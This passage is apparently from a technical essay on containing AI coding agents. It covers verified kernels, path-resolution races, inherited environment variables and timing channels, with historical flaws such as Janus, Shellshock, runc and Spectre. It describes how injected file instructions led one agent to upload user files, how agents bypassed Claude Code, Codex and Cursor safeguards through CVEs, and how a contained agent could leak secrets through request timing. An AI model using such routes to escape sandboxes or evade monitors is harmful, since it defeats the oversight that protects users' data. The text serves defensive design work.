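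The network policy for Anthropic's Cowork had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher found that instructions hidden in a file could lead the agent to upload a user's files through this service to someone else's account. The virtual machine and the destination check both worked correctly, but the design relied on the mistaken assumption that an approved destination would receive only approved kinds of request. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine.

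A verified hypervisor would not have prevented this, because the upload used a permitted route. The repair narrowed what the agent could do over that route. Strands Box applies the same idea to passwords for online services. The agent holds a placeholder, and a gateway outside the sandbox replaces it with the real password when sending the request. The agent can use the service but can't reveal the password, because it never receives it.

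Isolation makes such restrictions dependable. If the agent could reach the network without the proxy or read the gateway's memory, the narrower permissions would offer little protection. For an agent with broad permissions, a proved kernel is therefore most valuable when it protects a small, trusted component that imposes tighter limits, and much less valuable when it only surrounds the agent and everything the agent may damage.

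### Proofs written by AI

The effort required for seL4's proofs helps explain why verified kernels are rare, but AI has made it feasible for projects to prove more. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Anthropic notes that such work used to require years of expert effort. The project also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs totaled 180 million lines, an average of almost 1.5 million per library.

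In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied AI agents to the library that implements the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked Lean that connect the protocol's security properties to unmodified machine code.

These projects are strong evidence that writing proofs now takes much less labour. Line counts are a poor measure of the saving, because an automatically generated proof may be far longer than one a person would write. The results are also not directly comparable with seL4, because a library's security properties may be much narrower than a complete specification of its behaviour, and a kernel's parts depend on each other so closely that a small change can affect invariants throughout the kernel.

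Specifications are also harder to delegate than proofs. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 trusted lines describing the required properties and the processor's behaviour, three times the length of the original seL4 kernel's C code. Other projects can reuse the processor description, but somebody still has to decide what the software should guarantee, and people guided the agent that wrote the Signal specifications. If proofs took less work, it would be easier to verify an agent sandbox's file server, proxy and drivers as well as its kernel.

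## Symbolic links and races between check and use

Even a verified file server has an abstraction gap if its specification treats a file's name as the file itself. The kernel looks up the name each time a program uses it, and may find a different file each time.

### How the kernel finds a file

To open `/work/src/main.py`, the kernel starts at the root folder and looks up `work` there, then `src` in `work`, then `main.py` in `src`. This process is called path resolution. If a path has no leading slash, the kernel starts from the program's current working folder instead. The component `..` takes it up one level.

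A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path. When the kernel reaches one, it normally follows that path, which may lead anywhere on the machine. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, and nothing marks either entry as the original.

The rules for resolving a path are intricate. *WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer and colleagues) lists four things that determine whether the kernel follows a link under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems: the system call, whether the link is the last component of the path, the flags the program has set, and how many links the kernel has already followed. A trailing slash also matters. *SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) reports that Linux sometimes accepts the path `/tmp/f.txt/` even though `f.txt` is not a folder. The same path can also lead to different files in different programs, because each program has its own working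 folder and may have its own root.

### A valid proof about the wrong file

Suppose the project contains `/work/notes`, a symbolic link to the user's home folder. Code repositories can include links, so the agent need not have created this one. The agent asks to read `/work/notes/passwords.txt`. The wrapper checks that the path begins with `/work` and opens the file, which is outside the workspace.

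The refinement proof is still valid. The specification has the event "read `/work/notes/passwords.txt`", the wrapper opens a path with the same name, and the relation Q pairs the two. R1, R2 and R3 all hold. So does the invariant that Moon and Varshney proved for PocketFlow, because the recorded path starts with the workspace root. Dafny can't detect the problem because neither model describes which file a path resolves to.

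"Under `/work`" can mean several things, and each leaves a different gap:

| Meaning of "under `/work`" | What it wrongly allows |
|---|---|
| The text starts with `/work` | `/workshop/plan.txt`, or a path that leaves `/work` through `..` |
| The first component is `work`, and no `..` leads out | a path through a symbolic link to another folder |
| The path leads into `/work` after the wrapper follows all its links | a path that leads elsewhere by the time the kernel opens it |
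| The kernel itself reached the file without leaving `/work` | a hard link in `/work` to a file that also has a name outside |

The third row is about time. Let resolve(t, p) be the file that path p leads to when the directory tree is t, and let W be the set of files in the workspace. The owner wants resolve(t_use, p) ∈ W, where t_use is the tree when the kernel opens the file. A wrapper that follows links before checking the path establishes that resolve(t_check, p) ∈ W, where t_check is the tree at the earlier time of the check. This implies the owner's condition only if nothing relevant has changed in between. A flaw caused by such a change is called a race between check and use. Races can also involve data other than files. For example, LeanGuard's snapshots of company records could be out of date by the time a tool runs.

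### What the builders of Janus learned

Researchers met these problems long before AI agents existed. Janus, a sandbox they began developing in the 1990s, confined programs that handled untrusted files. MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025) gives the example of a web browser that starts Ghostscript to display a document. Ghostscript let documents read and write other files and start processes, so a malicious document could do a lot of harm.

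Later versions of Janus had two parts. A kernel module intercepted system calls and put the calling process to sleep, while an ordinary program examined each call and decided whether to allow it. If it did, the kernel then carried out the call. After several redesigns, Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls*, catalogued in 2003 the ways this arrangement could fail. Many of them were assumptions about the interval between the decision and the call:

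- Every symbolic link on the path still points to the same place.
- The program's working folder is still in the same position in the directory tree.
- The memory that holds the path still contains the same text.
- No other thread of the program has changed the working folder or the file handles they share.

Other processes or threads could make each of these false. Garfinkel noted that races involving the working directory had received little study, although they did not seem limited to sandboxes like Janus.

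Janus also had bugs that did not depend on a race, because it duplicated the kernel's logic. It initially worked out full path names itself, and its developers missed some of the rules. It also kept its own record of which network protocol each socket used, which could become wrong because the developers had forgotten a system call that duplicates file handles. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people reviewed it, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. This suggests that review is a weak check on assumptions that reviewers share with the programmers.

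The Janus team considered several rules that would prevent races over symbolic links by forbidding certain operations. None of them was sufficient:

| Rule | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|
| The program may not create links to files it can't freely access | Unsafe links may already exist, or other programs may create them |
| The program may not create or rename any links | It can still rename a folder, which changes where relative links inside it lead |
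| The program may not open a file through a link | The kernel's flag for refusing links applied only to the last component of a path |

Each rule sounds reasonable in a specification, and a proof that Janus enforced it would have been valid. But people wrongly believed that the rule implied the property they wanted.

The repairs that worked moved more of the work into the kernel. Janus's module copied each path into kernel memory before the check, so that no other thread could alter the path. The copying took about a quarter of the module's code, which was under 2,000 lines. The module also called the kernel's own function for resolving paths, in the context of the requesting program. This removed several hundred lines from the part of Janus that made decisions.

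Neither repair stops the directory tree from changing after the check. To address this, Garfinkel proposed that programs reach files through a trusted proxy, or follow a path one component at a time from a working directory that no other process can change. Janus did not support multithreaded programs, and Garfinkel knew of no similar tool outside the kernel that had solved the problem.

### Watson and system-call wrappers

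In 2007, Robert Watson showed that the same weakness affected a whole family of security systems, including commercial virus scanners, Systrace on OpenBSD and NetBSD, and two research tools. He describes the work in *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2007). All of these systems relied on system calls being atomic, meaning that nothing else could happen between the wrapper's check and the kernel's action. Watson found this was false even on single-processor computers, because the kernel can switch to another process partway through a call.

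Watson concluded that system-call wrappers are a bad idea unless the operating system is rebuilt around message passing. The alternative was to put the checks inside the kernel, at the points where it already holds the object being accessed. FreeBSD, Mac OS X and Linux all had frameworks for this by then. Landlock uses the Linux framework, so it can check access after the kernel has found the file.

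Watson's exception for message passing is relevant to seL4 because a file server there receives its own copy of a request, so the agent can't alter the path after the server has checked it. If the server alone manages the directory tree, it can also prevent changes to the tree until it has opened the file, but its developers would still have to prove that it does.

### Container tools and agent software

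Similar flaws appeared in later software despite these lessons. Container tools are especially exposed because they often run with the host's full privileges while handling files that the container controls. The table lists some flaws that developers have disclosed and repaired, with their numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| Software and year of disclosure | Assumption that failed | Repair |
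|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes volume subpaths, 2018 (CVE-2017-1002101) | a subfolder named in a container's settings lies inside the volume | open each component without following links, then mount the folder through its handle |
| Docker's copy command, 2019 (CVE-2018-15664) | a path that Docker has resolved inside the container still leads there during the copy | make the container's files the root of the tree for the process that does the copying |
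| Kubernetes volume subpaths, 2021 (CVE-2021-25741) | the mount program uses the handle it receives without resolving it to a name again | instruct the mount program not to do so |
| runc, 2025 (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881) | certain device and system files used in setting up a container are the genuine ones | verify the objects themselves and work through their handles |

The two Kubernetes flaws are related. The 2018 repair rightly replaced a name with a handle, but a standard program that ran later turned the handle back into a name. Such a repair has to cover every program between the check and the effect.

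In July 2025, Anthropic fixed two simpler flaws in its Model Context Protocol filesystem server, which gives agents access to a list of allowed folders. The server treated a path as allowed if its text started with the name of an allowed folder, so it also allowed a neighbouring folder whose longer name began the same way (CVE-2025-53110). It also let an agent reach files outside the allowed folders through symbolic links inside them (CVE-2025-53109). These flaws correspond to the first two rows of the table of meanings above. The repaired server compares whole folder names and checks where links lead.

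Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had similar problems. It also compared the beginnings of paths (CVE-2025-54794), and it could read a file that the user had forbidden by going through a link, because the rule applied only to the name the user had written (CVE-2025-59829). In 2025, Anthropic fixed the first problem by comparing fully resolved paths and the second by taking links into account when applying such rules.

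None of these four flaws depended on a race. A specification that covered links at all would probably have exposed them. Races are harder to rule out for a coding agent, because the user's editor, a version control program and the agent's own background processes may all change the workspace while the wrapper checks a path.

### Handles and confined resolution

When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a file handle, a number that refers to the opened file. The handle still refers to that file if the file is renamed or a link is changed. A wrapper can open the file first, check what it has opened, and then read from the same handle, so it checks and reads the same file. The wrapper must not share the handle until the check succeeds, because a leaked handle gives access without a further check on the path.

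Opening a file can have effects of its own, however, so it is better if the kernel never leaves the workspace in the first place. Linux has offered this since version 5.6 through the system call `openat2`. The calling program supplies a handle to a folder, a path, and flags that restrict how the kernel may resolve the path. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes these flags, among others:

| Flag | Effect on path resolution |
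|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | fails if any step leaves the given folder |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | treats the given folder as the root, so absolute links lead to places inside it |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | fails if any component is a symbolic link |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | fails at special links in `/proc`, which can lead out of a container |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | fails if the path crosses into another mounted file system or folder |

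With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the coding agent's wrapper could pass the kernel a handle to `/work` and the path `notes/passwords.txt`. The kernel would return an error when it reached the link to the home folder. A link from one part of `/work` to another would still work if it used a relative path.

If the kernel can't verify that a `..` component has stayed inside the folder, perhaps because another process moved something during the resolution, the call fails and the program may try again. A containment specification permits a refusal at any step, so this failure doesn't break the refinement.

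Forbidding all symbolic links would be simpler to specify, but the Linux man-pages warn that they are widely used and that a ban can break working programs. None of the flags excludes hard links, which early versions of Tether did not account for. A hard link can't refer to a file on another file system, so keeping the workspace on its own file system would prevent hard links to files outside it.

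`openat2` helps only programs that call it. Its flags are in a structure in the caller's memory, and a seccomp filter can't follow the pointer to that structure, so a filter can't require `lint` to set `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. The call is meant for trusted programs, such as a tool wrapper or a file server, that open files on behalf of untrusted ones. Landlock or a container has to confine programs that open files for themselves.

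Any proof that relies on `openat2` also assumes that the kernel implements it correctly. An earlier FreeBSD flag with the same purpose had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one modelled on the Linux version.

### SibylFS: a model of real file systems

A proof about files needs a description of path resolution, and the official description is in English prose. *SibylFS* replaces it with a mathematical model of about 6,000 lines. The model is a labelled transition system, like those in Moon and Varshney's theorem. Its labels are mainly system calls and their results, and its states include the directory tree, file contents, and each process's working directory and open files.

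Path resolution has its own 291-line module, which takes a path and returns a folder, a file, an entry that doesn't exist, or an error. The rest of the model works only with these results, so the definition of renaming a file, for instance, doesn't have to handle symbolic links in a path. A containment specification could adopt the same division and define its policy on resolved files instead of the text of paths.

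Ridge and colleagues tested real systems against the model by running 21,070 test scripts on more than 40 configurations. They recorded a trace of each run and used a program to check whether the model allowed it. Because a real system may behave in several acceptable ways, the program tracks every state the system could be in. If no possible state remains after a step, the system has departed from the model.

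The model has separate versions for POSIX, Linux, OS X and FreeBSD because the systems differ. In the first test run on OS X, about 5,000 traces failed for the system call `open` alone, and analysing the failures took four to six weeks. A wrapper proved correct for one system's rules might therefore be unsafe on another.

Ridge and colleagues also proved, for an earlier version of the model, that a call returning an error leaves the file system's state unchanged. A containment proof that pairs an error with the event "no effect" needs a fact like this.

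The model can represent another process changing a link between two system calls, such as a check and a later use. But it treats each call as taking effect at a single moment. A real kernel reads one folder after another, and the tree can change meanwhile. The tests don't cover such races either, because the test program couldn't force two calls to run inside the kernel at the same time. The model also omits `openat` and related calls, which resolve a path from a folder's handle. Ridge and colleagues expected these to be easy to add.

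### What WaVe proves about paths

The proof of *WaVe*, the verified WebAssembly runtime, goes further towards containment because it covers working code. It shows that a program accesses only files inside its assigned folder. Prusti, an automatic verifier, checks this against the developers' description of the system calls.

For a call that opens a path, the verifier requires the following:

1. The path is relative, and the kernel will start from the handle of the program's own root folder.
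2. No component that the kernel will follow is a symbolic link, because the runtime has already replaced each link with the path it contains.
3. No initial part of the path rises above the root folder.

The third condition uses a count that goes up by one for each folder entered and down by one for each `..`. For the path `../foo`, the count ends at zero, where it started, but drops to −1 on the way, so the runtime must reject the path.

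The code that expands links is complicated, but the proof only requires it to guarantee that the resulting path contains no links. A bug in this code might lead a program to the wrong file inside its folder, but not to one outside.

This approach catches a mistake that Johnson and colleagues found in Wasmer, another WebAssembly runtime. When a program tried to delete a folder, Wasmer checked the path and produced a safe version, but passed the original path to the operating system. Eight other operations used the safe version. In WaVe, the same mistake would stop the code from compiling, because the verifier could not prove that the original path was safe.

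The proof nevertheless depends on the directory tree not changing. WaVe queries the operating system to check whether each path component is a link, and the verifier then assumes that a component that is not a link will stay that way. Johnson and colleagues assume that each program has exclusive access to its folder, and acknowledge that another process with the right permissions could change the folder and defeat the check. Random testing of their description of the system calls found no errors, but such tests do not vary what other processes are doing.

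At the time, Wasmtime, a widely used runtime without such a proof, was better protected against this race because its developers had recently made its path resolution atomic. Adding atomic resolution to WaVe would remove the race, but Johnson and colleagues had not worked out what an attacker able to change the folder could do through the rest of the interface.

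## Environment variables and other inherited state

The meaning of a command, like that of a path, can change over time. The coding agent's policy approves calls to `lint`, but what `lint` does depends on its program file, its arguments, and the state it starts in. That state includes environment variables, the folder it runs in, files that an earlier program left open, and the contents of its configuration files. An event that records only the command therefore stands for many different effects.

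### What a program inherits

An environment variable is a named piece of text, such as `HOME` for the user's home folder, that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to the programs it starts. Under the POSIX rules in *exec(3p)*, the calling process either supplies an environment for the new program or passes on its own. The caller's open file handles stay open in the new program unless the caller has marked them to close. *More info on exec bug* (Lu, 1998) quotes a Unix standard under which the new program also inherits the working folder, the root folder and the user's identity. According to linuxjm's copy of the manual page for `execve`, the Linux system call that starts a program, a process keeps all its attributes except a few that the page lists.

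| Inherited state | What it can change when the agent runs `lint main.py` |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | where `lint` looks for libraries, settings and temporary files |
| Working folder | which `main.py` it reads |
| Root folder | what every absolute path means |
| Open file handles | which files it can use without opening them |
| User identity | which files the kernel lets it open |

A program often finds its configuration files through its working folder or an environment variable, so the effect is much the same as if the process that started it had passed it those files.

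Let E(c, s) be the set of effects that command c can have when it starts in state s, and let P be the set of permitted effects. The owner wants E(c, s) ⊆ P for every state s in which the agent can start c. A reviewer who approves `lint` has usually considered only the ordinary states.

Published specifications can leave out inherited state. In the contracts of David and colleagues, the event for starting a program contains the arguments and a hash of the program file, but not the environment or working folder. Their file events use standardised paths, so the software that builds those events has to account for the working folder. Arguments aren't standardised in this way, so `main.py` can refer to a different file in each folder. The monitor also can't distinguish two calls to `lint` that differ only in their environment.

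The enforcement theorem still holds, because it assumes the monitor also receives an event for each file access and network request that `lint` makes. The omission matters most where approving the command is the last check, as in a tool wrapper.

### Variables that change the code

Most Linux programs keep part of their code in shared libraries, which the dynamic loader finds and loads each time the program starts. According to *ld.so(8)*, the variable `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` gives the loader extra folders to search, and `LD_PRELOAD` names libraries to load before all others, which can replace functions the program would otherwise use. Whoever sets these variables can change the code that runs without changing the program file or its hash.

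This was already a problem for programs that run with more rights than the user who starts them. The user chooses the environment, so the loader has a secure-execution mode for such programs. In this mode, it ignores or restricts certain variables and removes them from the environment the program receives.

The manual page lists 22 of these variables, and its version notes show that the protection was added gradually. `LD_DEBUG`, for instance, appeared in version 2.1 of glibc, the library that includes the loader, but the loader did not ignore it in secure-execution mode until version 2.3.4. The loader began ignoring `LD_ORIGIN_PATH` in that mode in version 2.4, and version 2.13 tightened the rule for a third variable.

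The loader enters this mode when a program gains rights as it starts, or when a Linux security module requests it. A coding agent's harness and its tools normally run as the same user, so `lint` gains no rights and the loader applies every variable. The owner trusts `lint` more than the model that calls it, but the loader doesn't check for that difference.

### Shellshock

Bash is a shell, a program that interprets and runs commands. It can pass a user-defined function to another copy of bash by storing the definition in an environment variable. On 24 September 2014, Weimer announced in *CVE-2014-6271* (2014) that Stéphane Chazelas had found a flaw in this feature. When bash received such a definition, it also ran any code that followed the definition, whatever the variable's name.

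The flaw was serious because other software routinely puts strangers' text into environment variables. *Shellshock* (Wheeler, 2014) lists web servers that used variables to pass details of a request to a script, and OpenSSH servers on which an administrator had limited a user to specific commands. The OpenSSH case closely resembles an agent's list of approved tools. The server ran the command that the administrator had approved, but the user could also make bash run something else. The administrator had assumed that the text in a variable does nothing unless a program looks up that variable by name.

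The original repair made bash stop at the end of the function definition. But bash still parsed every variable that looked like a function, and nobody had designed its parser to withstand hostile text. Tavis Ormandy reported an exploitable parser error the same day, and researchers soon found four more. Early test scripts were too narrow in the same way. They checked only whether bash ran code placed after the definition, so a vulnerable copy could pass.

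Weimer then wrote a fix that addressed the assumption itself. Bash now looks for functions only in variables whose names have a special prefix and suffix. Attackers could control the values of certain variables but not their names, so their text no longer reached the parser. NetBSD and FreeBSD instead stopped Bash from importing functions automatically. In *CVE-2014-6271*, Bash's maintainer, Ramey (2014), rejected that as the default because more programs relied on exported functions than people thought.

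The flaw in bash dated from the 1980s. Wheeler quotes the security researcher Michal Zalewski as saying that most people would not have thought bash worth auditing. The official description in Ubuntu's *CVE-2014-6271* (2014) covers any situation where something sets the environment "across a privilege boundary". A specification that models only commands cannot represent that boundary.

### The runc flaw of 2024

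Docker and other container tools use runc to start containers. On 31 January 2024, Sarai's *runc* (2024) disclosed a flaw that Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk had found. While setting up a container, runc held internal file handles that it had marked to close when the container's program started. But one was still open when runc set the program's working folder, and a working folder is a reference that a new program inherits. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024), the container's program could therefore start in a folder on the host's file system.

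The developers had assumed that closing a handle would end the access it gave. Version 1.1.12 of runc checks that the working folder is inside the container, and closes the handles it doesn't need before the container's program starts. Sarai explains that the check could not prevent every form of the attack and that only closing the handles was a complete defence. Closing them was awkward to implement because runc had to use internal parts of its programming language's runtime.

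In a refinement proof, the flaw concerns condition R1, which pairs the initial states of the specification and the mechanism. A model that describes a container only by its visible folders could satisfy R1 even if the real program started with access to something else. The model's initial state would also need to include the working folder and the open handles.

### Approved commands in coding agents

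Codex's shell tool lets the model choose a working folder for each command. *CVE-2025-59532*, a September 2025 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a bug that made Codex treat this folder as the root of the area where commands could write, even if the folder was outside the user's project. The sandbox's ban on network access still worked. Version 0.39.0 instead bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session.

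A proof might have missed this bug. The invariant "every write is under the root" could hold at every step, because the root changed with the model's request. The specification also has to require that the root stay fixed, whatever action the model proposes.

Cursor, a code editor with an agent, has a mode in which commands on a list run without the user's approval. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708*, published in January 2026, certain shell built-ins could run in this mode without being on the list and could change environment variables that influence trusted commands. An agent under the control of malicious instructions could therefore change what those commands did. The shell carries out built-ins itself, so a monitor that records only program starts would not record them. Version 2.3 fixed the flaw.

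Claude Code had several flaws of this kind:

- It asks for confirmation before writing to protected folders, such as the `.claude` folder that holds its settings. OSV's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Directory Change Bypasses Write Protection* (2026) reports that it did not properly validate changes of working folder combined with writes, so some writes went ahead without confirmation. Version 2.0.57 fixed this.
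- GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes a check for read-only commands that misread some commands involving `IFS`, a variable that controls how the shell splits text into words. The check had approved a different command from the one the shell ran.
- Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new project before it runs commands from the project's settings. According to Lutra Security's *Claude Code arbitrary code execution via git worktree commondir trust dialog bypass* (2026), some versions based this decision partly on a file in the project without validating its contents. A malicious project could therefore pass as a folder that the user already trusted.

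The harness inherits state too. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection* describes a flaw in which Claude Code let the shell interpret an environment variable's value as part of a command. NVD's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) dates the flaw's disclosure to April 2026. The flaw could take effect without any change to a tool call, so a specification of the tool calls alone would not have covered it.

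### Recording the inherited state

One remedy is to add the missing fields to the event, so that the policy applies to the pair (c, s) instead of c alone. The coding agent's policy could then allow `lint` only if its working folder is `/work` and `LD_PRELOAD` is not set. This lets different tools run with different settings.

It is hard to decide which settings are safe. A list of forbidden variables can miss one, as the loader's list has in the past, and each program may respond to variables of its own. A list of permitted variables and values is safer, but the monitor will block any legitimate tool that needs a setting the author did not anticipate. Configuration files add to the work because the event would have to include a hash of every configuration file the program might read.

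The mechanism must also be able to read the state. `execve` receives the environment as addresses in memory, which a seccomp filter can't follow. A tool wrapper can read the environment of the programs it starts, but `lint` may start further programs with a different environment.

### Starting from a fixed state

Alternatively, trusted code can start every program in the same state s₀, with a short list of variables, a fixed working directory and no unnecessary file handles. The owner then needs only E(c, s₀) ⊆ P to hold. An event that records only the program and its arguments becomes accurate, because the fields it omits never vary. The proof is also easier because it needs an invariant about the code that starts programs, whereas approving variables one by one requires claims about how each program interprets them.

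Wheeler similarly recommends that programs that cross a security boundary should extract the variables they need and erase the environment. In the exchange that Ramey quotes, Mark Bannister notes that `sudo`, which runs a command with another user's rights, resets the environment by default. The runc fix applies the same principle to file handles.

Clearing inherited state reduces compatibility. In the same exchange, Weimer argues that shell scripts get part of their power from their openness to the environment, and that too many scripts rely on that openness for a security update to remove it. Coding agents are likely to face the same problem, because development tools often use variables to select a compiler or find a package server. An agent also could not change folders or set a variable in one command and rely on the change in the next. A practical design would probably clear everything,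 restore the few values that the task needs, and record those values in the event.

Clearing the environment wouldn't stop `lint` from reading the project's configuration file, which a stranger may have written. An agent with permission to edit the workspace could also change that file and then make an approved call to `lint`. The owner would have to protect such files from writes, as Claude Code tries to do with its settings folder, or supply `lint` with a fixed configuration.

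### Observed effects and inherited state

A monitor that checks effects, as *Tether* does, doesn't have to predict how a variable will change a command. If a setting makes `lint` load a different library, the trace records that the library was read, along with any file or network operations its code performs. *Tether* also tracks file handles as one process starts another, so it can still identify a file that was already open when a program received it.

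This approach reduces speed and causes false alarms, and its event mapping still depends on inherited state. For example, the tracer needs a process's working directory to translate a relative path into a file. A program can also inherit a password in an environment variable without reading a file, so a monitor that follows data from file to file may have nothing to label. Removing passwords from the environment before the agent starts avoids that problem.

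## Timing channels

A contained program can leak a secret without causing any forbidden events, by varying the timing of permitted ones. Suppose the web-testing agent has found a password, and an attacker controls the site it is testing. The contract allows the agent 10,000 requests. If the agent waits either a short or a long time before each request after the first, the attacker can read one bit from each of the 9,999 gaps, enough for about 1,250 characters of text. Every request satisfies the contract. David and colleagues acknowledge that delays between events can carry information.

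### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that belongs to somebody else. The customer wants to be sure that the service can't transmit the data to its owner. A service that gives wrong answers leaves evidence, but a leak generally leaves none. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

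| Kind of channel | Example |
|---|---|
| Storage | the service writes the data to a file that its owner can read |
| Legitimate | the service encodes the data in the bill for its work |
| Covert | the service varies how heavily it uses the computer, and another program notices the change in speed |

Lampson defined a covert channel as one that nobody intended for communication at all. Later researchers also apply the term to hidden storage channels and call a covert channel a timing channel if the receiver has to measure time.

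One of Lampson's storage channels requires only permission to read. Some systems prevent a file from being open for reading and writing at the same time. If the service opens a file to read it, the owner's attempt to write to the file fails, and the owner learns one bit. On such a system, limiting an agent to reading files would not stop it from sending information.

Lampson proposed that the customer determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, for example by slowing the service down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. A less demanding option was to limit how much information a channel could carry. Reducing the effect on speed doesn't close a channel, because a suitable code can still get the data through, only more slowly.

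In a 1975 reply summarised in Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner discussed closing timing channels by showing each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. However, users can also judge time from outside the system. Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty.

### A model without a clock

The earlier example of a secret bit h and an output o shows why a proof can miss such a leak. Suppose a program always displays 0, but takes one millisecond if h is 0 and two if h is 1. In a model without a clock, its traces are (0, 0) and (1, 0). The output is the same for both secrets, so the program satisfies noninterference. If each trace also records the time taken, the traces become (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2), which shows that anyone with a clock can learn h.

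Differences in speed can also arise in hardware that programs share. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. It affects how quickly a program gets its results but not the results themselves, so it is left out of the processor's instruction set, which is the official description of what the processor's instructions do. When two programs take turns on a processor, the first may push the second's data out of the cache. The second program's data then takes longer to read, and by timing its reads, that program can infer which part of the cache the first one used. This works even if the kernel gives the two programs entirely separate memory.

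The seL4 developers acknowledge that their proofs do not cover timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) states that the kernel's verification "has no concept of time". According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023), the developers initially considered a proof about timing infeasible.

### Spectre and Meltdown

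In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most of the processors then in use. Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and running instructions before checking the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results. Software developers had treated these speculative instructions as if they never ran, but they leave traces in the cache that a timing channel can reveal.

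Meltdown broke the assumption that a program can't use data it has no permission to read. On the affected processors, speculative instructions could use such data before the permission check took effect. Operating system developers responded by unmapping most of the kernel's memory while ordinary programs run.

Language-level isolation depends heavily on the assumption that code never acts on an input that fails its checks, and Spectre broke that assumption. A browser's JavaScript engine, for instance, may run untrusted code in the same process as other data and rely on checks to keep the code within its own memory. The processor can speculatively execute past a check and read outside that memory before the check fails. Browser makers responded by making clocks less precise and putting different websites in separate processes. A proof that sandboxed code stays within its memory rules out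 such reads only if its model of the processor includes speculation.

Spectre also made covert channels a more serious threat. They had seemed to need a malicious program on the inside to send the secret. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) point out in *Time Protection* that a Spectre attack can construct the sender from pieces of innocent code, so trusting the program that holds the secret isn't enough.

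### Time protection in seL4

Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems should protect time as they already protect memory. Time protection means that nothing one security domain does can affect how fast another runs, where a domain is a group of programs that the kernel isolates from the rest. They built it into an experimental version of seL4:

| Shared resource | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
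| Small caches and predictors inside the processor core | resets them whenever it switches domains |
| Larger caches | gives each domain its own part |
| The kernel's own code and data | gives each domain a separate copy, apart from about 9.5 KiB |
| The time a switch takes | waits until the longest possible switch would have finished |
| Interrupts from devices | accepts only those assigned to the current domain, apart from the timer's |

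The kernel divides the larger caches by colouring. The physical address of a page, or block of memory, determines which part of the cache can hold it. Pages that map to the same part have the same colour. A cache of size S has S/(wP) colours, where P is the page size and w is the number of slots available to each address. The second-level cache of the Intel processor in the tests has 256 KiB / (8 × 4 KiB) = 8 colours. The kernel can give two domains four colours each, so that they never compete for space.

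A separate copy of the kernel is necessary because the kernel's code also occupies the cache. In one experiment, Ge and colleagues coloured the memory of two programs but let them share a kernel. One program could still send 395 bits per second to the other through its choice of system calls. With separate kernels, the measured leak fell below what their tool could detect.

Resetting the core can itself leak information, because the kernel must first write changed data back to memory, which takes longer when there is more of it. On the Arm processor, this channel carried about 1.4 bits per measurement until the kernel was changed to wait for a fixed time.

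The overhead was modest. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds on either processor, or 0.3% of a typical ten-millisecond turn. Resetting every cache would have taken 3–4%. Benchmark programs limited to half the cache colours ran an average of 3.4% slower on Intel and 1.1% slower on Arm, including the longer switches, and the worst slowdown was 11%. Lipner's pessimism therefore looks overstated, at least for leaks of this kind.

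However, one channel remained on the Intel processor. Ge and colleagues traced most of it to the data prefetcher, which loads data that a program seems likely to need. The kernel had no practical way to reset the prefetcher. It also cannot divide the capacity of the connections between cores, so to confine a program that might deliberately leak, the researchers had to assume that only one domain runs at a time. Their design prevents Spectre attacks between domains, but they expected that only better hardware could prevent Meltdown.

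### Proving it for hardware nobody can fully describe

In 2019, Ge and colleagues thought that the formal methods of the day could not prove any substantial system free of timing channels. Four years later, Buckley and colleagues proved the absence of timing channels under certain conditions.

Murray's team preserved seL4's confidentiality under refinement by removing observable choices from the specification. Buckley and colleagues could not do the same for timing channels, because manufacturers deliberately leave some details unspecified, such as the order of memory accesses and what a cache keeps. They instead track the touched addresses, a set that includes every memory location the processor might access while a domain runs. Their proof covers every sequence of reads, writes and cache flushes within that set, which is much like applying havoc to the hardware instead of the AI. The sequence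 can depend only on state that the running domain can observe.

Suppose domain A holds a secret and domain B runs next. Let f be the state that the kernel can reset, p_A and p_B the two domains' parts of the larger caches, and t the time. The argument has three steps:

1. While A runs, the secret may influence f, p_A and t. It can't influence p_B, because A's touched addresses all belong to A's part.
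2. During the switch, the kernel resets f to a fixed value f₀ and waits until a fixed time T.
3. B can then observe only f₀, p_B and T, and none of them depends on the secret.

If T came before the slowest possible switch ended, B's start time could still vary with the secret. The model also flushes any shared kernel data from the larger caches.

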